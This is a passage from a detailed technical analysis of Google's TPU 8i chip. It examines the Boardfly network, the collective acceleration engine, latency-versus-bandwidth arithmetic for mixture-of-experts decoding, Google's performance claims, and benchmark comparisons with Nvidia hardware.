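Engineers saved 80 microseconds per layer by merging two small collectives, which gives an idea of the fixed overhead. Both were all-gathers, which give every chip a copy of the data held by all the others. One carried the IDs of the experts the router had chosen for each token, and the other carried the weight given to each expert's result. At four bytes per weight and eight experts per token, the weights for 2,000 tokens come to 64 KB, which a single Ironwood link can carry in less than a microsecond. Nearly all of the 80 microseconds was therefore some kind of overhead, which a software change was enough to remove.

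Ibarra and colleagues also describe a change that more closely resembles the CAE. Ironwood has four SparseCores, small processors that work alongside the two TensorCores. Google's engineers wrote a reduce-scatter that runs on the SparseCores so that the TensorCores could continue with other calculations. The reduce-scatter first adds the numbers from each chip's two compute dies, using the fast connection between them, and then exchanges the sums with other chips. It works in chunks, adding one while the next is in transit.

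With prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, throughput rose by between 4.1% and 14.2%, depending on how many requests the system handled at once. With the lengths reversed and 512 requests in progress, it rose by 26.1%. Reasoning models also produce long answers to short prompts, so this second result is more relevant to the TPU 8i. The result does not show how much of the gain came from using separate processors, because the new version also reordered the additions and overlapped them with the transfers.

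Moving a collective from the TensorCore to a SparseCore sometimes made it slower, because starting work on a SparseCore takes time. If the data is small enough to fit in SRAM, the TensorCore can finish sooner. For Qwen3.5, the software now keeps small all-reduces and all-gathers on the TensorCore. This raised throughput by 2.7% with 64 requests in progress and by 5.7% with 128.

Decode depends heavily on small collectives, so the CAE has to avoid the same problem. Its position next to the links should help, but Google has not published how long the engine takes to start an operation. If it takes several microseconds, the software may again have to leave the smallest collectives to the TensorCore.

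### What the chip loses with SparseCore

The TPU 8i has one CAE in place of the four SparseCores. Tom's Hardware calls the CAE a "fixed-function block", meaning it carries out a set of built-in operations, whereas a SparseCore is programmable. According to *TorchTPU* (Basile, Voznesensky and colleagues, 2026), a paper about running the PyTorch framework on TPUs, a SparseCore can in principle run every operation that the XLA compiler accepts from a program, but is slower than a TensorCore at ordinary matrix arithmetic.

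SparseCores are best at fetching scattered data. Each has 16 small units that can follow separate streams of data. JAX's *SparseCore Kernel Writing* recommends them for random memory access, sorting and groups of uneven size. In that guide's example on Ironwood, fetching about 4.2 million rows in random order from a table took 4.05 milliseconds on the SparseCores and 18.1 milliseconds on the TensorCore. The TensorCore version used the compiler's standard code, so a hand-written kernel might have narrowed the gap.

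Recommendation models rely on this kind of lookup. The TPU 8t keeps its SparseCores, and Gupta and Mugazambi present them as central to that chip. So an operator with large lookup tables has a reason to serve such models on the 8t or an older TPU.

Mixture-of-experts models also rely on the SparseCores in Ironwood. Before an expert can process its tokens, the chip has to collect them from different places in memory into one block. The SparseCores do this while the TensorCores multiply matrices. Ibarra and colleagues report that an improved version of the SparseCore code raised throughput by 12%, so this step has a noticeable effect on performance. Google has not said which part of the TPU 8i takes it over.

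For small batches, however, the engineers found it faster to reorder the tokens on the TensorCore by multiplying them by a matrix of zeros and ones. This raised throughput by 7.3% with 64 requests in progress and by 5.1% with 128. Losing the SparseCores should therefore matter less when a pod serves a few users quickly than when it processes large batches or long prompts.

### In-network reduction at Nvidia and Google

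Nvidia's systems can also add up data in the network, but their switches do the adding. In an ordinary ring all-reduce among eight processors, each processor sends 1.75 times the size of its data in 14 steps. With a switch that can add, each processor sends its data once, and the switch sums all eight contributions and returns the total.

Boardfly has no packet switches, so the chips have to do the adding along the way. Their I/O dies already forward other chips' messages, so ServeTheHome's description of the CAE's work as "in-network" is reasonable. Google has not said whether the engine can add to a message passing through to another chip. If it can work only on data addressed to its own chip, the software has to divide each all-reduce into rounds like the seven described above.

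XPU.pub writes that Nvidia has long offered collective acceleration, originally for scientific computing, but that it is unclear how many customers use it. Google's main users are its own teams, who can more easily adapt their software to the engine.

Ibarra and colleagues say that in many of their forthcoming measurements, small messages between experts take less time on a TPU torus than through a single Nvidia switch, even though they cross more links. If the published results confirm this, the time spent starting, handling and finishing a message can matter more than the number of links it crosses.

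### What the compiler hides

Most programmers will never deal with the CAE directly. Gupta and Mugazambi write that XLA handles the engine's synchronisation and the network's layout, and that JAX, PyTorch and Keras code written for Ironwood will run on the new chips.

XLA has more control over collectives than compilers for other hardware do. Programs for Nvidia processors usually call a separate library, NCCL, for collectives. Basile and colleagues explain that on a TPU, a collective is an operation in the program that XLA compiles. XLA can therefore start the collective early and schedule other calculations while the data is in transit.

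This works only if all the chips run identical compiled code around each collective. Otherwise, the chips may wait for each other forever or overwrite the wrong memory. PyTorch allows different chips to run different code, so Google's PyTorch software for TPUs compiles each collective as a separate small program by default. XLA then cannot overlap the collective with other work, which can reduce overall performance by 30% to 40%. Programmers can avoid this loss by marking a section of code as identical on every chip, but a mistake in the marking can cause the same failures. Basile and colleagues are working on another solution, which runs these small programs on the SparseCores alongside the main calculation. On the TPU 8i, the CAE would have to do this instead.

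XLA does not always overlap communication and calculation effectively, even when it can. The Sail Research engineers wanted each chip to multiply one slice of the data while the next slice was arriving. XLA's version saved about 0.45 milliseconds per layer, out of the roughly 1.3 they thought possible. They then wrote their own kernels in Pallas, which took 2.98 milliseconds to run the four combined operations in each layer, compared with 4.25 for XLA. The calculated minimum was 2.43.

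Gupta and Mugazambi say that Pallas will also give programmers access to the CAE. Existing Pallas kernels may need changes, however. The code in JAX's SparseCore guide stops with an error on chips without a SparseCore, such as the TPU 8i. Kernels that pass data around a ring are written for chips that each have a direct link to the next. A TPU can send data to any chip in its pod, but JAX's communication tutorial advises against longer routes because the programmer cannot control congestion along the way.

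Putting the chips in the wrong order can slow a kernel down. On a square of four TPU v6e chips, the standard numbering puts diagonally opposite chips, which have no direct link, next to each other in the ring. Sail Research found that this made its first kernels about half as fast as they should have been, with no warning from the software. A Boardfly pod has many more pairs of chips without a direct link, so a kernel written for a torus could run correctly on it and still be slow.

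Public documentation for such work is still thin. JAX's *Pallas Changelog* does not mention the CAE or the TPU 8i in any release through 16 July 2026, and the list of chips in JAX's *TPU Hardware Reference* ends with Ironwood. Unless Google documents the engine by the time the chip goes on sale, outside customers will have to rely on XLA to use it.

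## Does Boardfly suit reasoning models and agents? The argument step by step

Google presents the TPU 8i as a chip for reasoning models and agents. The argument for giving it a new network has five premises:

1. Reasoning models and agents spend much of their time on long, sequential decoding.
2. In a mixture-of-experts model, any chip may need to exchange data with any other at nearly every layer.
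3. These messages are small, so their travel time depends on latency and not on bandwidth.
4. Latency grows with the number of hops.
5. Boardfly has fewer hops than a torus.

If all five premises are true, Boardfly should deliver answers sooner. Gupta and Mugazambi argue for most of them in their description of the chip. The premise about small messages comes from Ma and Patterson, who argue generally for low-latency networks in inference hardware.

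Ma and Patterson recommend networks with more direct connections, such as trees, Dragonfly or tori with many dimensions. They also recommend letting the network carry out part of each collective and keeping spare chips nearby so that a failure does not force a job to move. The TPU 8i follows much of this advice, with Boardfly, the CAE and what appear to be four spare groups. Ma and Patterson also propose letting a chip continue with an earlier result or made-up data when a message is late, provided that the answers stay good enough. This would make long routes matter less.

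### How much decoding is sequential

Demand seems to be moving towards long, multi-step work. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that many TPU customers asked for tests with long contexts and many turns because spending on inference is shifting towards those workloads.

Speculative decoding reduces the number of sequential passes. If the large model accepts enough guesses to produce three tokens per pass on average, a 10,000-token chain of thought takes about 3,300 passes instead of 10,000. A faster network then saves only a third as many seconds, but the rest of the decoding time shrinks by about the same proportion, so the network's share of the total stays roughly the same.

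Diffusion models are a more serious exception. They produce all their output at once and refine it over several rounds. Ma and Patterson write that diffusion increases only the demand for arithmetic, unlike the other trends they examine. If language models switched to diffusion, the main reason for building a chip like the TPU 8i would weaken. Low latency also has little value when nobody is waiting, such as when a company processes a large archive overnight.

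Memory may be the main problem for reasoning models. Ma and Patterson list memory capacity and bandwidth as primary bottlenecks for these models, but treat network latency as a consequence. A long chain of thought fills the KV cache, a bigger cache may require more chips, and more chips mean more network hops. For mixture-of-experts models, they list network latency as a primary bottleneck.

More memory per chip could therefore partly substitute for a better network. Ma and Patterson propose stacking flash memory as manufacturers now stack HBM, which would give each machine about ten times the capacity. Flash wears out with repeated writing, so it would suit a model's weights but not a KV cache, which changes with every token. Moving the weights to flash would still free HBM for caches, and the model would need fewer chips.

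### Which chips exchange data

The software that Ibarra and colleagues describe copies every token to every device rather than sending tokens to arbitrary chips, so the communication pattern is the same whichever experts the router picks.

The waste grows with the size of the group. With eight devices, each token goes to seven others, and its eight experts may well be on four or five of those. With 64 devices, each token goes to 63 others, although its experts are on at most eight devices. An operator who spreads a model over hundreds of chips therefore has good reason to send tokens only where they are needed. Any chip may then need to reach any other, as Gupta and Mugazambi argue.

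Model designers can also limit how far tokens travel. DeepSeek trained its V3 model so that the experts for any one token are on no more than four of eight servers. This reduces the load on the network but restricts the choice of experts for each token.

Short routes between chips matter even when the traffic is predictable. If every chip needs a copy of every token, the exchange cannot finish until each chip's data has reached the chip farthest from it. The same applies to the all-reduce in a model without experts, and Ma and Patterson list network latency as a primary bottleneck for ordinary decoding too.

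### When messages are small

One copy of a token's state in DeepSeek-V3 takes up 7 KB at one byte per number. If a TPU 8i has six links of 200 GB per second in each direction, the copy takes 35 nanoseconds to cross one link. Even if every chip on a seven-hop route waited for the whole copy before forwarding it, the seven transfers would take only about 250 nanoseconds in total. Doubling the bandwidth would therefore save very little time on a message this small.

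Prefill is very different because its communication time depends mainly on bandwidth, and a few hops more or less would hardly change it. For a prompt of 8,192 tokens, each sent to eight experts, the dispatch step in a single layer produces about 460 MB of copies. If eight chips share the work, each has to send about 57 MB, which takes almost 50 microseconds even with all its links running at full speed. The results coming back are twice as large.

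Decode falls between these two cases because the amount of data depends on how many users share each pass. On a job of 1,024 chips with 32 tokens per chip, the busiest Boardfly links need about 9 microseconds to carry the dispatched copies. If each hop added an illustrative one microsecond, the longest route would take seven microseconds, and transfer time would equal hop delay at about 25 tokens per chip, or 25,000 users across the pod. If each hop took only 0.2 microseconds, the two would be equal at about five tokens per chip.

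Many operators would want more users than that. In the earlier example of DeepSeek-V3 on 64 chips, each chip could read the caches of nearly 240 conversations within a 10-millisecond pass. With 240 tokens per chip on a 1,024-chip job, dispatch would take nearly 70 microseconds per layer, about ten times the assumed delay from seven hops. Speculative decoding also adds traffic, because a pass that checks five tokens per user sends five times as much data.

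So latency matters most in a service that gives fast answers to relatively few users, while bandwidth matters more in one that fills its chips with requests to reduce the cost of each token. Boardfly may still be the better network for the second kind of service, because of its bandwidth rather than the number of hops. A full pod has about twice as many links across its middle as a plain torus.

### What a hop costs

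Starting a transfer and detecting its arrival take time whatever the distance, so the time for one message is roughly:

time = fixed cost + hops × delay per hop + size ÷ bandwidth

Suppose the fixed delay is 5 microseconds, each hop takes 0.2 microseconds and the message is tiny. A 16-hop route takes 8.2 microseconds and a seven-hop route takes 6.4. Cutting the number of hops by 56% therefore cuts the time by only 22%. Shorter routes alone could produce the "up to 50%" improvement in latency that Google advertises only if the fixed delay were no longer than the time two hops take.

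Ibarra and colleagues found that a torus often delivers small messages sooner than an Nvidia switch, which they count as a single hop. Hop counts therefore look like a poor guide to delivery time. However, the researchers' preview of the result is one sentence long and gives no times, message sizes or numbers of chips.

If the finding holds up, we cannot use hop counts to rank networks built from different hardware. A message through an Nvidia switch crosses two cables and a switch chip, while a hop on a TPU network crosses one cable between neighbouring chips. The fixed overheads may also differ. Boardfly and the torus use the same kind of link, so comparing their hop counts is fairer.

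The finding also weakens the case for replacing the torus. If several torus hops take less time than one trip through a switch, each hop must be fairly quick, and removing nine hops would save little time. But the measurements may not have included long routes. A torus of 64 chips, close in size to Nvidia's 72-processor rack, has no route longer than six hops, so a test at that size would reveal little about 16-hop routes.

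Traffic makes the number of hops matter more than it does in the formula, because a message may have to queue at each link on its route. The delay per hop can be short on an idle network and much longer on a busy one.

### What nine fewer hops are worth

Each of DeepSeek-V3's 58 expert layers needs two exchanges, dispatch and combine. The longest route in an 8 × 8 × 16 torus is nine hops longer than the longest in Boardfly. If each hop takes one microsecond, the saving is:

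9 hops × 2 exchanges × 58 layers × 1 microsecond = 1,044 microseconds, or about 1 millisecond per token

The one microsecond is an assumption, not a Google figure, and the true value may well be lower. Light needs only about 100 nanoseconds to travel through 20 metres of fibre, so most of the microsecond would have to be time spent inside the chips. The saving changes in proportion:

| Delay per hop | Saved per token | Share of 10 ms | Share of 2 ms | Saved over 10,000 tokens |
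|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 microsecond | 1.04 ms | 10% | 52% | 10.4 seconds |
| 0.5 microseconds | 0.52 ms | 5% | 26% | 5.2 seconds |
| 0.2 microseconds | 0.21 ms | 2% | 10% | 2.1 seconds |
| 0.1 microseconds | 0.10 ms | 1% | 5% | 1.0 second |

At 10 milliseconds per token, a user receives 100 tokens per second. Saving a full millisecond per token would raise this to about 111 and shorten a chain of 10,000 reasoning tokens from 100 seconds to 90, a difference most users would probably not notice.

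At 2 milliseconds per token, the same saving would cut the wait for 10,000 tokens from 20 seconds to less than 10. The torus might not reach this speed, because at one microsecond per hop its longest routes would take up 1.86 of the 2 milliseconds, leaving almost no time to read weights and do arithmetic. Boardfly's longest routes would take up 0.81 milliseconds. The network therefore matters most to services that sell very fast answers.

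These figures favour Boardfly because they assume every exchange takes the longest route. For a single token with eight randomly placed experts, the farthest expert is only about five hops closer in Boardfly, which reduces the saving from 1.04 to 0.58 milliseconds. But with many users in each pass, some token will nearly always need one of the longest routes, and if the chips wait for one another, that token delays them all. Comparing Boardfly with a twisted torus, whose longest route is 12 hops, would also reduce the saving to 0.58 milliseconds.

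The calculation also assumes that the chips do nothing useful while messages are travelling. Software can often hide the delay by alternating between two halves of a batch, which works well when batches are large. When they are small, both halves need many of the same weights, so the chips spend more time reading memory. The delay is therefore hardest to hide in services that use small batches, which also have the most to gain from a faster network.

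Software overheads can be much larger than either figure. Even at a generous one microsecond per hop, nine hops in each of two exchanges add up to 18 microseconds per layer. Merging two small collectives on Ironwood saved about 80 microseconds. Ibarra and colleagues also describe an unfinished change to the code that sorts tokens by expert, which cut one sort from 107 to 22 microseconds.

The hops still matter, because they account for a growing share of what remains as engineers remove these overheads. The CAE should also increase that share, since it speeds up the work inside the chip. Gupta and Mugazambi write that shorter routes keep the engine from waiting for data.

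### How many chips a fast service would use

The example puts one copy of DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 chips in each network. An operator with a torus would probably use fewer chips, because each added chip reduces the time to read weights but may lengthen the routes.

The table adds these two times for a single pass. It assumes one byte per weight, a model split evenly, enough users to need every expert, and one microsecond per hop on the longest route. It leaves out KV caches, arithmetic and fixed overhead, so real passes would take longer.

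| Chips | Reading the weights | Weights and hops, torus | Weights and hops, Boardfly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.22 ms | 1.91 ms | 2.03 ms |
| 128 | 0.61 ms | 1.54 ms | 1.42 ms |
| 256 | 0.30 ms | 1.46 ms | 1.12 ms |
| 512 | 0.15 ms | 1.54 ms | 0.96 ms |
| 1,024 | 0.08 ms | 1.93 ms | 0.89 ms |

The torus is fastest at 256 chips. Beyond that, the extra hops add more time than the chips save by sharing the weights. Boardfly's longest route is seven hops at all of these sizes, so adding chips keeps reducing the time, though by less and less. With each network at its best size, Boardfly saves 0.58 milliseconds per token, little more than half of what it saves when both have 1,024 chips. If each hop takes 0.2 microseconds, the torus is fastest at 512 chips and the saving falls to 0.19 milliseconds.

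DeepSeek-V3 itself might gain less than this. It has 256 experts in each layer, so dividing it evenly over more than 256 chips requires splitting experts across chips, which adds communication. If the operator keeps the experts whole and stops at 256 chips, Boardfly saves 0.35 milliseconds per token. A model with thousands of experts would make better use of a full pod.

At 64 chips, the torus is slightly faster. A service that runs each copy of its model on a few dozen chips therefore has little reason to choose Boardfly for its hop count, unless each copy fits in a single 32-chip group.

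### What agents add to the wait

Mixture-of-experts models slow an answer down by adding exchanges between chips to every token, while agents add tokens, further model calls and time spent on tools, whatever kind of model they use. An agent whose model fits on one chip gains nothing from Boardfly. A chatbot that gives short answers with a huge mixture-of-experts model uses the network for every token, but has few tokens to speed up.

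An agent might make 20 calls in sequence, each with half a second of prefill, 500 tokens of output and a two-second web search. At 10 milliseconds per token, decoding takes 100 seconds, the searches take 40 and prefill takes 10, for a total of 150 seconds. If Boardfly saves the full 1.04 milliseconds per token, the task takes about 140 seconds, or 7% less.

At 2 milliseconds per token, decoding takes only 20 seconds and the whole task takes 70. Boardfly would then halve the decoding time but save only 15% of the total. As the model gets faster, searches and other work outside the TPUs make up a larger share of the wait.

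Other improvements can shorten the parts that Boardfly does not affect. An agent's calls tend to begin with the same instructions and a growing record of earlier steps. With prefix caching, which Ibarra and colleagues call crucial for agents, the system keeps the KV cache for this text, so each call needs prefill only for what is new. They report that Qwen3.5 needed special handling on TPUs because most of its layers keep a running summary that each new token overwrites. The software now saves copies of the summary at regular points in the text.

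Gupta and Mugazambi want the TPU 8i to run millions of agents at once, and they argue that lower latency in collectives also raises throughput. It can, if the chips would otherwise sit idle waiting. But serving more agents per chip makes the batches larger, which shifts the limit from latency to bandwidth. An operator who wants each agent to finish quickly would therefore need different things from the network than one who wants to run as many agents as possible.

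### Google's simulation of the two networks

The only direct comparison of the two networks for serving is a simulation in *Coco*, most of whose authors work at Google. With the batch size and the division of the model held fixed, communication limited speed in the torus, while computation limited it in Boardfly.

This supports the central claim because everything else was fixed, so only the network can explain the change. But the paper does not give the model, the number of chips, the batch size or the delay assumed for each hop. It also gives no times, so a reader cannot tell whether Boardfly was 5% faster or twice as fast. Even a small improvement can move the bottleneck if the two limits were already close.

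The result also doesn't show whether fewer hops caused the improvement. A TPU 8i needs to use each FP4 weight for about 290 tokens before arithmetic becomes the limit. If arithmetic really did limit the simulated chips, both the batches and the total traffic must have been large. Boardfly's greater bandwidth could then explain the improvement better than its shorter routes. But "compute-bound" may be a loose term here for everything that happens inside a chip, including reading memory.

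Holding the division of the model fixed isolates the effect of the network, but it also has a drawback, since a torus may do better with a different division. According to the paper, a typical question from designers is why the simulator picks 64-way expert parallelism for a dragonfly network but only 16-way for a torus. The paper's explanation is that the simulator usually tried the wider division on the torus and found something faster. Comparing both networks at 64-way would therefore exaggerate the gain from switching. A fairer comparison for a buyer would use the best arrangement for each.

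The 64 in that question is puzzling because a 64-chip torus has shorter routes than 64 chips in Boardfly. The number may refer to devices rather than chips. Software treats each Ironwood chip as two devices, one for each compute die. If the simulator does the same for the TPU 8i, 64 devices are 32 chips, exactly one Boardfly group. The longest route in a group is three hops, compared with five in a 32-chip torus. But the designer's question is only an illustration, and the paper does not specify the hardware behind it.

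In *Coco*'s comparison of the TPU 8i with Ironwood, the larger SRAM helped mixture-of-experts models only when they had fewer than 64 experts and answers had to arrive in under two seconds. In those cases, the software could load the experts' weights into SRAM ahead of time. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts per layer and Qwen3.5 has 512, so neither would benefit in this way.

### TPU 8tx as a test case

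Google's later TPU 8tx contains the silicon of the 8t training chip, but Google sells it mainly for running models. Tom's Hardware lists Boardfly as its network, as does TechRadar, citing the Taiwanese outlet INSIDE. This suggests that the torus was not good enough for inference, since Google could have kept it. Radar Digital's *Google launches TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max for artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of Google's announcement, mentions only a low-latency network, without naming it.

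If the press reports are right, the 8tx makes it possible to judge Boardfly separately from the TPU 8i's other new features. The 8t silicon has no CAE and only a third as much SRAM as the 8i, so neither a CAE nor extra SRAM can explain a lower latency in the 8tx. Google claims "up to two times lower" latency, which would be a large gain from a change of network.

The size of the claimed improvement is plausible if it refers to the longest routes. With 1,024 chips, the longest route in the torus is 2.3 times as long as in Boardfly, while the average route is only about 1.5 times as long. The latency of a whole message would halve only if the fixed delays were small. Neither TechRadar nor Radar Digital says whether the figure refers to a message, a token or a complete answer, or how many chips Google used.

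The 8tx also has a different host processor. AMD says its Epyc chip prepares data and coordinates the work of the TPUs, so the processor could affect how quickly an answer begins. The confidential system must also encrypt data in host memory and in transit. TechRadar reports that Google puts the performance loss from this protection near zero.

Google also had practical reasons to reuse Boardfly, since it was already building the network for the TPU 8i, and Tom's Hardware reports that combining existing parts lets the company develop specialised systems in months instead of years. The choice still shows that Google's engineers consider Boardfly suitable for chips they designed for a torus, at least in smaller systems. They also intend the 8tx for fine-tuning models and for training agents on private data, which suggests they do not consider the torus essential for training until a job is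 too large for a single Boardfly pod.

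## Performance claims, tests so far and the comparison with Nvidia

Google makes three main performance claims for the TPU 8i, and each comes with an "up to":

| Claim | Conditions | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% better latency | "Communication-intensive" workloads | Not stated |
| Up to 80% better performance per dollar | Particularly large mixture-of-experts models with low-latency targets | Ironwood |
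| Up to 2x performance per watt | None stated | Ironwood |

Gupta and Mugazambi word the claims this way, but other Google pages are less precise. In the April announcement, Vahdat gives the 80% figure without "up to" and says it lets businesses serve "nearly twice the customer volume at the same cost". A company that runs a small model or processes documents overnight doesn't meet the conditions and should expect less. ITPro also reports 40% lower latency than Ironwood on an idle network, but that figure describes Virgo, the data-centre network outside the pod.

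If performance per dollar rises by 80%, each token costs 44% less. None of the claims shows how much of the gain comes from Boardfly.

### What else could explain the gains

Vahdat attributes the 80% to the combined effect of larger memories, the Axion hosts, the faster and rearranged network, and the CAE. He does not list FP4, which may matter more than any of them.

Ironwood has no native FP4 arithmetic, so it would be natural to compare a model running in FP8 on Ironwood with the same model in FP4 on the 8i. The weights would be half the size and the 8i's memory is 17% faster, so the 8i could read the weights 2.3 times as fast during decode. An 8i that generated tokens 2.3 times as fast could cost 30% more per hour than Ironwood and still deliver 80% better performance per dollar, even without any gain from the network. The real effect would be smaller, because operators may not store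 KV caches in FP4.

Google has not said which format it used. If it used FP8 on both chips, faster memory accounts for only 17%, and the network, the CAE and the new hosts probably contributed a good deal.

Counterpoint Research reports that Google now buys the HBM itself instead of paying a supplier's markup. Such a saving would improve performance per dollar even if the chip were no faster.

Gupta and Mugazambi tie only the latency claim directly to Boardfly, and they credit the improvement to the smaller number of hops. But Google also doubled the bandwidth between chips. If the baseline is Ironwood, that change alone would halve the time for any exchange limited by bandwidth, which matches the claimed 50% reduction. Comparing two TPU 8i systems, one wired with Boardfly and the other as a torus, would isolate Boardfly's effect. ITPro writes that Google recorded the improvement "after implementing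 Boardfly", which may refer to such a test, but it gives no details.

Performance per watt also depends on the number format. According to ServeTheHome, Google's speakers at Hot Chips linked the TPU 8t's doubled performance per watt to training methods that mix FP4 with more precise formats. The 8i's peak arithmetic rate is 2.2 times Ironwood's (10.1 petaflops in FP4 against 4.6 in FP8). If Google counts peak operations, the 8i could draw 10% more power than Ironwood and still reach the claimed figure. In that case, a customer who pays by the token might gain less than the claim suggests, because decode rarely comes close to peak arithmetic.

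### Google compares the pod with 256 Ironwood chips

Google compares the arithmetic per pod of the TPU 8i with that of a system of only 256 Ironwood chips. XPU.pub uses the same baseline when it writes that the inference pod grew 4.5-fold to 1,152 chips.

Ironwood's largest pod has 9,216 chips, and the choice of baseline changes the result completely:

| | 256 Ironwood chips | 9,216 Ironwood chips | 1,152 TPU 8i chips |
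|---|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic | 1.2 exaflops | 42.5 exaflops | 11.6 exaflops |
| HBM | 49 TB | 1,769 TB | 332 TB |

The new pod has almost ten times the computing power and nearly seven times the memory of the small system, but only about a quarter of the computing power and a fifth of the memory of the full one. It uses 4.5 times as many chips as the small system, so better chips account for at most about a 2.2-fold increase in computing power.

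The 256-chip Ironwood system also has shorter routes than the 1,024-chip torus in Google's hop count. Its 4 × 8 × 8 torus has a diameter of 10 hops, compared with 16 for the larger torus, so the 56% reduction applies only to the larger one. Going from 256 Ironwood chips to a full Boardfly pod reduces the diameter by 30%, to 7 hops, while connecting 4.5 times as many chips. If Google also used 256 Ironwood chips to measure performance per dollar, some of the 80% gain may come from spreading the model over more chips, which a larger slice of Ironwood would already allow.

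### No public test of the TPU 8i so far

Google's deadline for general availability is the end of 2026, but Tom's Hardware still listed all four eighth-generation systems as "coming soon" on 12 November, and Google Cloud did the same two days later. No release, customer result or benchmark for the TPU 8i appears to have followed by early December.

Results for MLPerf, an industry benchmark suite, came out on 16 November. Google (2026) announced ten results in the training round, all for Ironwood or Nvidia's Grace Blackwell rather than the new TPU generation. That round would have suited the 8t better than the 8i. On the same day, NVIDIA (2026) published inference results for its newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, in a separate MLPerf test called Endpoints, and claimed the lead on agent workloads.

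Customers' experience so far is with older chips. Google Cloud says that the trading firm Citadel Securities runs research workloads two to four times as fast on Ironwood, at 30% lower cost, but does not say what Citadel used before. Vahdat says TPUs have nearly 100 customers, some of whom install the chips in their own data centres. Shan and colleagues name Oracle, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among them.

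### The Ironwood tests

The closest independent evidence comes from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark for serving models. In September 2026, Ibarra and colleagues published the benchmark's first TPU results. They compared Ironwood with Nvidia's B200 and newer B300 on Qwen3.5, using long prompts and short answers. All three used FP8, ran prefill and decode on the same chips, and generated one token per pass, without speculative decoding.

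| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens at 100 tokens/s per user | 18.1 cents | 22.2 cents | 27.6 cents |
| Cost per million tokens at a 20-second median response | 9.8 cents | 10.6 cents | 13.2 cents |
| Tokens/s per chip at 20 tokens/s per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Average time to first token at that setting | 5.4 s | 3.8 s | 2.4 s |

Ironwood's best result was at 20 tokens per second per user, where it processed 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300. The B200 was cheaper in a small range around a median response time of 30 seconds.

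Most of Ironwood's advantage comes from its price. SemiAnalysis estimates that an Ironwood chip costs Google $1.03 an hour to own and run. The published ratios imply about $1.21 an hour for an outside buyer, compared with roughly $1.73 for Nvidia's B200 and $2.26 for its B300. At 20 tokens per second per user, Ironwood's throughput was only 5% higher than that of the Nvidia chips. At 100 tokens per second per user, the same hourly costs imply that it processed about 14% fewer tokens than a B200 and 18% fewer than a B300. Ironwood's raw throughput therefore fell relative to the Nvidia chips as response speed rose, and Google designed the TPU 8i for fast responses.

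The conditions also helped Ironwood. Nvidia's processors can run FP4, with some loss of quality, and Nvidia keeps the lead when they use it, according to Ibarra and colleagues. Google's engineers had spent hundreds of hours tuning the software for this model. The hourly costs are SemiAnalysis's estimates, and an error in them would change every figure in cents.

Ironwood did less well against the GB300 NVL72, a rack that joins 72 B300-class processors. In that comparison, the rack ran prefill and decode on separate processors, while Ironwood still ran both on the same chips. Ironwood was competitive for very fast and very slow responses, but in between the rack delivered about 30% more performance per dollar, even when Ironwood was priced at Google's internal cost. Ibarra and colleagues expected the gap to close within months, once outside users could separate the two stages on TPUs too.

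The gap may have closed already. On 27 November, Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) wrote in *AWS Challenger*, an article mainly about Amazon's Trainium3 chip, that Trainium3 and TPUs were matching or beating the GB300 on the cost of generating tokens. If so, better software on the same chip closed the gap in less than three months.

### What carries over to the TPU 8i

These results provide almost no evidence about Boardfly. Ibarra and colleagues describe configurations for Qwen3.5 that split the model across eight devices, which is only four Ironwood chips because each chip counts as two devices. Four TPU 8i chips fit on a single board. A test on four chips cannot show how either network performs across hundreds. The comparison with the GB300 also cannot show whether Ironwood lost because of its network or because it did not separate prefill from decode.

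Google builds chips for less than Nvidia charges for its own, and this may also be true of the 8i, but Google has not published a price for it. If outside buyers got the full 80% improvement at 100 tokens per second per user, the cost of Qwen3.5 would fall from 18.1 to about 10 cents per million tokens. If that reduction depended on FP4, some of it might come from lower quality.

Much of the software work should carry over too, apart from the parts written for the SparseCores. This will complicate comparisons between generations. For models with a single key-value head per device, for example, a new KV cache layout doubled the space available for the cache on Ironwood. With 128 requests in progress, throughput rose by 16.5% and the median time to first token fell by 95%, because requests no longer had to wait for space. If the TPU 8i were tested with 2027 software and compared with Ironwood's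 results from September 2026, gains like this would look like hardware improvements.

### Software for outside customers

Google has long had its own mature software for serving Gemini on TPUs. Outside companies that run open-weight models mostly use vLLM or SGLang, two open-source programs that receive requests, group them into batches and manage the KV caches. Both support new models on Nvidia's processors first.

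Until recently, vLLM ran many models on TPUs by translating their PyTorch code into JAX, while SGLang had a separate engine written in JAX. Each new model or feature could need extra work to run on TPUs. TorchTPU lets PyTorch treat a TPU as an ordinary device, so the two programs can reuse more of their existing code. XLA still compiles the code, and the most demanding operations still need kernels written for TPUs.

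In April, Vahdat and Lohmeyer described TorchTPU as a preview for selected customers. It was still in private beta in early September. By mid-November, Google Cloud was calling it open source and listing versions of vLLM and SGLang that use it.

Several features that matter for reasoning models and agents reached outside customers late. In September, Ibarra and colleagues listed speculative decoding, separate servers for prefill and decode, and moving KV caches to host memory as unfinished. Google had separated prefill and decode for Gemini for years but had started preparing the feature for outside customers only a couple of months earlier.

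Serving a few users quickly required separate tuning, because software set up for hundreds of simultaneous requests did unnecessary work when handling only four or eight. For example, it padded small batches with dummy tokens and then loaded experts' weights to process them. With prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each, one round of fixes raised throughput by 22.9% for four requests and 18.1% for eight. With longer prompts, the same fixes raised throughput by 9.2% for four requests but lowered it by 5.3% for eight. Outside buyers of the TPU 8i who want very fast answers will depend on this kind of software tuning as well as on the network.

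Some models also fit TPUs poorly. Ironwood's grid of multipliers is 256 numbers wide, but the attention step in Meta's Llama 3 8B works with vectors of 128, so at least half of the grid is wasted during that step. OpenAI's gpt-oss uses vectors of 64, which wastes at least three quarters. Nvidia's processors work on smaller blocks and waste much less. Ibarra and colleagues say that a model with convenient dimensions takes weeks to tune, while one without them needs new kernels just to reach parity. Google has not published the width of the 8i's grid.

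### Seventy-two fast chips or a thousand slower ones

The TPU 8i will compete with Nvidia's Rubin, the processor in the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. Tom's Hardware reports that Rubin has 50 petaflops of FP4 arithmetic for inference and 22 TB per second of memory bandwidth. Its article *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* lists 288 GB of HBM4 for Rubin, the same capacity as the 8i. AMD's MI455X has 40 petaflops and 432 GB of memory.

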